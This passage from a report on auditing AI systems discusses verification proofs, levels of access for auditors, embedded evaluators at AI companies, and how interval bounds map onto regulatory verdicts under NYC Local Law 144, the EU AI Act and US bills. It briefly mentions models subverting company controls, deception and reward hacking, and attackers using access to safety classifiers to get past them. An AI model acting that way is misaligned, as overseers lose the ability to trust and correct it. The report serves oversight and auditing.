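4. The auditor reruns a random selection of about 1/*g* inputs and compares the results with the owner's.

To shift the average by *g*, the owner would have to falsify at least a share *g* of the results. If *g* is 0.01, an auditor who reran a random 300 of the owner's roughly 10,000 evaluations would have a 95% chance of catching at least one false result, since 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

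At the GPT-6 Astra prices and query lengths used earlier, this would save the auditor about $290. If people have to judge the outputs, at an assumed $5 per judgement, the saving would be $48,500. Couteau and colleagues also prove that no procedure of this kind can use substantially fewer evaluations.

The auditor must still collect about 1/*g*² inputs if they have to come from real users, but needs only about 1/*g* if a public program generates them. The program can start from a random value, such as a lottery result, drawn after the owner has fixed the model. The owner can then evaluate the model once, and any number of auditors can check the results. But artificial inputs may not resemble real ones, and the proof doesn't cover an owner who changes the model after seeing the generated inputs.

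Random replies are a problem for these proofs because an honest owner and auditor can get different results from the same input. Couteau and colleagues allow for some disagreement, but *g* has to be more than twice the average disagreement. In the loan example, two runs of the same application under name B would disagree about 49% of the time, so *g* would have to be above 0.98. The proof would then be useless unless both sides could fix the random seed or compare probabilities instead of decisions.

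These proofs can cover many measures, including accuracy, gaps between groups and how often a deterministic model's output changes when someone edits the input. They make it easier to verify quantities that queries can already measure, but they don't narrow any interval in the table.

### Whether black-box access is enough

Casper and colleagues argue that a model has too many possible inputs for an auditor to understand it from queries alone. Auditors have to guess which inputs matter and may miss backdoors and unusual failures. They also can't test a filter separately from the model behind it. A developer who knows the test questions can correct the answers without fixing the underlying problem.

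Cen and Alur compare black-box access with access to the training data, the training procedure or the model's design without its weights. Of these, only black-box access shows how the specific system behaves. Auditors can also use it before release, and can reuse the same queries after a developer changes the model's architecture. Cen and Alur conclude that auditors need black-box access at a minimum, but accept that it isn't always enough. It can't show the developers' intent, for example, which often matters in US law.

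These positions are compatible, because black-box access can be both necessary and insufficient. The disagreement is about how much more access to ask for. Casper and colleagues want deeper access whenever an audit requires more scrutiny. Cen and Alur think access to the whole development process is often unnecessary, and that auditors should first define the requirement and then work out what evidence would test it.

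In the worked examples, the most useful kind of additional access depends on the claim, which supports Cen and Alur's approach. But they go too far when they describe black-box results as "guaranteed to be faithful to how the AI system would behave in practice". That guarantee fails if the provider treats auditors differently from other users or replaces the model.

Casper and colleagues' case for white-box access is strongest for finding failures, because white-box tools can lead an auditor to a trigger that random queries would miss. For bounding how often failures happen in real use, they make a stronger case for outside-the-box access.

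They also criticise Google's 2021 claim, made while lobbying the EU, that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. The loan model is a counterexample, since an auditor could identify its sampler from its code but not from its ordinary replies.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Some outside evaluators now have much deeper access than the public APIs provide. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, access to their most capable internal models. The access included the models' raw reasoning, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI don't return through their public APIs.

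In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access". *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, reports that the team has six members with company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic doesn't pay METR for the work, and METR accepts no donations from AI companies or their employees. Critics still see a potential conflict of interest and want stronger government regulation.

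METR will publish its findings, and Anthropic can't veto them. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) quotes terms that let Anthropic require redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

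OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November, with four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. Two of the projects show how specific the access is:

- Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the company's controls. The team will study training, evaluations and internal use, and can publicly explain the limits on its work.
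- Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting high scores without doing the task as intended).

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access in September. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilot and the choice of assessors but argues that the pilot doesn't keep that promise.

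The scope of access limits what an evaluator can conclude. If an evaluator examines 80% of a company's internal uses of a model and finds no misconduct, then without further assumptions, misconduct could still occur in anywhere from 0% to 20% of all uses. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model just before release may miss some of the most serious risks. These may arise earlier, while the company is using the model internally, and may depend on whether its monitoring covers every use.

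Apollo Research's and Transluce's projects concern misaligned behaviour, so they won't show whether a name affects hiring decisions. But Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove specific claims the developer has made and publish the results, a format that could suit other subjects too.

When some evidence is confidential, the public can be left with wider bounds than the evaluator. If confidential logs show that a failure rate is below 0.6%, but the published evidence only supports a limit of 5%, readers have to trust the evaluator for the difference. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* tries to address this by marking each conclusion that draws on non-public evidence. For that review of an Anthropic risk report, METR saw a draft of an internal review and five passages missing from the report's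 public version, and received answers to more than two dozen questions.

### Security and confidentiality

Deeper access creates security risks. Charnock and colleagues warn that even token probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture, and that attackers can use access to safety classifiers to learn how to get past them. Evaluators who work with several companies might also accidentally pass on trade secrets. Companies would need staff to set up and supervise the access. Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these risks with measures such as temporary accounts, activity logs and on-site work, though they base this largely on experience in other industries.

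Casper and colleagues suggest "de facto white-box" access, in which the auditor can run any analysis on the model but can't copy its weights. This would be enough for patching, probing and searching the weights for triggers, while reducing the risk of theft.

A provider could support some of the experiments in the table while revealing even less. To measure the effect through the reasoning, the auditor has to combine the reasoning from one prompt with a second prompt, but doesn't have to read it. The provider could store the reasoning, attach it to the second prompt and return only the letter of the chosen answer. With four options, each reply could reveal at most two bits about the hidden text. This would give the auditor the same estimate of 0.25 with little risk of distillation, although the auditor would have to trust the provider to attach the right text.

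Traffic shares and version records are relatively safe to disclose, because they needn't include users' messages or the model's weights. Logged requests are more sensitive, since they may contain private conversations. A provider could let auditors examine a random sample of these requests on its premises, with names and contact details removed. However, auditors of hiring decisions may need the names.

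## When a bound is narrow enough for a regulatory decision

A regulator usually needs to know only whether an effect is above or below a limit. An interval is sufficient for that if it lies entirely on one side of the limit, regardless of its width.

### Three verdicts

The auditor compares every value in the interval with the limit and returns one of three verdicts:

- Met: every value complies.
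- Breached: every value violates the limit.
- Undetermined: some values comply and others don't.

If the bounds are sharp, resolving an undetermined verdict takes another kind of data or a further assumption.

The interval of 33% to 77% from the loan audit is 44 points wide, but it rules out the claim that the name changes fewer than 20% of decisions. An interval of 19% to 21% would be only two points wide, but it would not settle whether the claim is true.

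In the earlier hiring example, the name's audited effect of 0.03 became a range of −0.02 to 0.08 in real use, because the system might handle up to 5% of traffic differently. Imagine a law under which changing the name may not change the callback rate by more than 0.05 in either direction. The verdict is undetermined. If the provider's logs show that the system could have handled at most 2% of traffic differently, the interval becomes

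0.98 × 0.03 ± 0.02 = 0.009 to 0.049

and the limit is met, before sampling error.

Sampling error matters a lot because the upper bound is only 0.0006 below the limit. If both callback rates are near 50%, the auditor would need about 3.6 million queries per name to be 95% confident that the true upper bound is below 0.05. At the GPT-6 Astra prices and query lengths used earlier, that would cost about $217,000. If the auditor could instead show from the logs that the share is at most 1%, the upper bound would be 0.040, and 12,500 queries per name would be enough, at a cost of about $750.

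### The burden of proof

The burden of proof determines which end of the interval matters. If the regulator has to prove a breach, the smallest possible effect must exceed the limit of 0.05. The interval runs from −0.02 to 0.08, so the regulator loses and the tool stays in use. If the provider has to prove compliance, the largest possible effect must be within the limit, and at 0.08 it is not, so the provider loses. Job applicants bear the risk of an undetermined verdict in the first case, and the provider and its customers bear it in the second.

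The burden of proof also affects disclosure, because a provider that wins whenever the verdict is undetermined has little reason to open its logs. Drawing on financial auditing, Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification, and that disputes go to arbitration. For an interval, this could mean setting any quantity the provider refuses to disclose to the value least favourable to the provider.

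Putting the whole burden of proof on providers can be too strict. No set of queries can rule out every hidden trigger, so a law that required providers to prove, without any assumptions, that a model has no hidden triggers would ban every model. A workable law therefore has to specify which assumptions an auditor may rely on, as well as who bears the burden of proof.

### The value of further access

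An auditor can define the value of a further kind of access as the chance that it would change the verdict. Suppose an auditor with the interval of −0.02 to 0.08 thinks there is a 60% chance that the logs would put a low enough upper bound on the share of differently handled traffic to decide the case, which gives the logs a value of 0.60. Token probabilities have a value of zero here because they provide no information about that share.

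To compare this value with a cost, the regulator has to put a price on a verdict. If a verdict is worth $500,000, the logs are worth up to $300,000. The regulator then weighs that amount against the time of the auditor and the provider's staff, and the risk to users' privacy.

A provider may prefer some kinds of access because they can only help its case. When the audited effect is 0.03, lowering the cap on differently handled traffic can never produce a verdict of "breached", because the interval always contains 0.03. Testing that traffic directly could produce one. If that traffic made up 5% of the total, the overall effect would exceed 0.05 whenever the effect within it was above 0.43. An auditor who accepts only the access a provider offers may therefore never get evidence that could show a breach.

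### Deciding when the verdict is undetermined

A regulator has to act even when the verdict is undetermined, since leaving a tool in use is also a decision. Charles Manski calls this a decision under ambiguity, in which the decision-maker knows the range of possible outcomes but not their probabilities. He argues that officials can choose reasonably without pretending to have a point estimate.

Take the interval of −0.02 to 0.08 again, and suppose that each point above the limit does as much harm as each point below it does good. Two common criteria give opposite answers:

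- Maximin chooses the action with the best worst case. Allowing the tool could leave the effect 0.03 above the limit, while suspending it has no such risk, so maximin suspends it.
- Minimax regret chooses the action whose largest possible mistake is smallest. Allowing the tool could be wrong by 0.03. Suspending it could be wrong by 0.05, because the effect might be zero. Minimax regret therefore allows it.

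If harm above the limit counted twice as much, the maximum regret from allowing the tool would be 0.06, and a regulator using minimax regret would also suspend it.

Manski also recommends diversifying. If the regulator allowed the tool for 62.5% of applications, the largest possible mistake would fall to about 0.019 in either direction. This phased rollout could also produce new evidence if the regulator used it to collect the data the first audit lacked. However, it would subject similar applicants to different procedures, which is awkward for a law about equal treatment.

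Officials can cite a wide interval as a reason to wait, and a provider can keep an interval wide by withholding records. These are real risks, but a single number based on an unstated assumption would only hide the uncertainty. It would be better for the law to set in advance what happens after an undetermined verdict, such as suspension unless the provider supplies specified records within 60 days.

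### What a rule has to specify

An auditor can apply the three-verdict rule only if the law, or a standard based on it, states what to measure and where the limit is. In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) say that a testable claim about robustness needs to specify the system under assessment, the behaviour, an acceptance criterion and the conditions. For example, an image classifier might have to keep a minimum accuracy when the images contain a stated amount of noise.

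The verdict can depend on the choice of estimand. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) use the COMPAS dispute as an example in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*. ProPublica had judged the algorithm by the defendants it wrongly rated high-risk, while the developer argued that it was calibrated, meaning roughly that a given score implied the same chance of reoffending in each group. An auditing tool confirmed both claims.

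Differences and ratios can also conflict. If callback rates are 10% and 7%, the three-point gap is within a five-point limit, but the lower rate is only 70% of the higher one. If the rates are 60% and 54%, the six-point gap exceeds that limit, but the lower rate is 90% of the higher one.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City's rules for Local Law 144 define the estimand precisely. They require a selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. For tools that score candidates, the audit instead uses the share of each group that scores above the median.

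The law sets no limit on the impact ratio. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), guidance from the city department that enforces the law, says employers don't have to take any specific action based on an audit's results. Anti-discrimination laws still apply. The closest thing to a threshold is the federal four-fifths rule, which treats an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) notes that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has called it "merely a rule of thumb" and that it is not the legal standard for discrimination.

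Under the access terms, auditors must use historical data when there is enough of it, so a paired-name experiment would not normally satisfy the law, even though it would be better evidence about whether names affect decisions.

The law does require one figure that auditors need to calculate bounds, the number of people whose sex or race is unknown. Gerchick and colleagues used this number to calculate how much the missing data could change each impact ratio. They collected 116 audits and found that 83% lacked demographic data for some applicants. Most reported ratios were above 0.8, but 70% could have been below 0.8 if all the applicants with missing data belonged to the group in question. If those applicants had the same demographic mix as the others, the share was 28%.

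The worked example in the city's own rules has the same problem. The imaginary tool selected 170 of 390 Black applicants and 412 of 797 white applicants, which gives an impact ratio of 0.84. The example leaves out another 250 people whose sex or race is unknown. If all 250 were Black and the tool rejected them all, the ratio would be 170/640 divided by 412/797, or 0.51. If it selected them all, the ratio would be above 1. We therefore can't tell whether the tool meets the four-fifths rule.

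Auditors could narrow such intervals by inferring race from surnames and addresses, but DCWP prohibits inferred demographic data in these audits. The rule keeps bad guesses out of the audits but leaves the intervals wide. Some auditors ignore the missing data altogether. Gerchick and colleagues found one that declared tools to have "passed" when it had no demographic data for most applicants.

The law has been in effect since July 2023 (Cunningham and Witt, 2026), but enforcement has been weak. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the state comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025, citing problems with complaint handling and inaccurate compliance reviews. According to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the department agreed to adopt most of the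 comptroller's recommendations.

### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. An auditor can't check an interval against that requirement until a technical standard, a contract or a court sets a numerical threshold. The maximum fine for breaching these obligations is already specified, and Owotogbe and colleagues give it as €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

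The Act's access terms resemble the value-of-access test. Under Article 74, as adopted in 2024, authorities can demand a high-risk system's source code only if they need it to assess compliance and if testing and documentation have proved insufficient. The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, so companies and auditors need to check which duties already apply.

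The voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to have independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risks, with some exceptions. But signatories set their own criteria for acceptable risk, so an outside evaluator may have to judge a company against a limit the company chose, using access that the code describes only as "appropriate".

### Bills before the US Congress

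Congress has three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, but none was law as of 4 December 2026. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up an evaluation regime and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in how far they go:

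- The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, which puts the burden of proof on the developer.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.
- The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.

The version of the FRONTIER Act introduced in July would have required independent audits and incident reports, with duties that depended on a developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

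Under any of the three proposals, an audit's usefulness would depend heavily on the estimands, limits and access terms the new regulator chose. Developers may need auditors before it makes those choices. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

| Rule | What to measure | Limit | Access or data | Status in December 2026 |
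|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | Impact ratios by sex and race | None | Historical data, or test data if there is too little | In force |
| Four-fifths rule | Ratio of selection rates | 0.8 | Selection records by group | Federal rule of thumb |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | "Appropriate" level | Documents and data first, source code as a last resort | Adopted; application dates vary |
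| EU code of practice | Systemic risks | Set by each signatory | "Appropriate" access | Voluntary |
| US frontier AI bills | Mainly for a new regulator to decide | Mainly for a new regulator to decide | Varies by bill | Not law |

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit of a frontier AI company deserves. They call their cost estimates very uncertain.

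| Level | Main access | Duration | Estimated cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Queries to several versions of a model, its reasoning and token probabilities; safety classifiers on or off; some internal information | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Grey-box access, samples of logs and training data, internal safety documents, staff interviews | Months | $1 million or more | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; sophisticated fraud |
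| 3, high | White-box access to all models, training data, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Compromised monitoring or hardware; collusion |
| 4, very high | Everything above, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion |

The proposal calls level 1 model access black-box, but it includes token probabilities, which make it grey-box under the definitions used here. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026, they considered only level 1 achievable immediately. They thought level 3 might be feasible by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027, if serious investment began soon.

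The levels describe confidence in findings about a company's safety and security as a whole, so a higher level doesn't always narrow the interval for a particular claim. In the hiring example, the unknown is the share of traffic the system handles differently. A level 1 auditor would largely have to take the company's word for that share. A level 2 auditor checks that the audited system matches the deployed one, which could support an upper bound on it. White-box access at level 3 would add little if the logs were already enough to reach a verdict.

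### What an audit report should state

Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit reports describe their scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. The description of scope should state what the auditor left out and why, for example because access was refused. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) offers a report template, based on business accounting, for reviews that cover how an organisation built a system as well as what the system does.

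For a causal claim, readers also need enough detail to check the verdict and see how far it depends on assumptions:

1. The estimand, including the population it covers. For the hiring audit, this could be the average change in the callback rate from replacing a Black-coded name with a white-coded one, across all applications that customers submitted in October.
2. The access the auditor had, requested and didn't get. The report should say who chose the prompts and log entries.
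3. Each assumption, and whether the evidence for it comes from the auditor or the provider.
4. The interval with and without each important assumption, including sampling error.
5. The limit, the verdict and who had the burden of proof.
6. The dates of testing, the model version and the settings.

As an example of the fourth item, suppose the hiring auditor had a limit of 0.05 in either direction, sent 20,000 queries per name, and found an effect of 0.03, with both callback rates near 50%.

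| What the reader accepts about differently handled traffic | Effect in use, with sampling error | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1 to 1 | Undetermined |
| The provider's statement that it is at most 5% | −0.029 to 0.086 | Undetermined |
| The auditor's finding from the logs that it is at most 1% | 0.012 to 0.048 | Met |

The report should also state when its findings no longer apply. Brundage and colleagues propose that each certification list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and that a material change trigger a downgrade or review. If a model has only an undated name, such as GPT-6 Astra, the report has to rely on the query dates and describe any checks for changes during that period.
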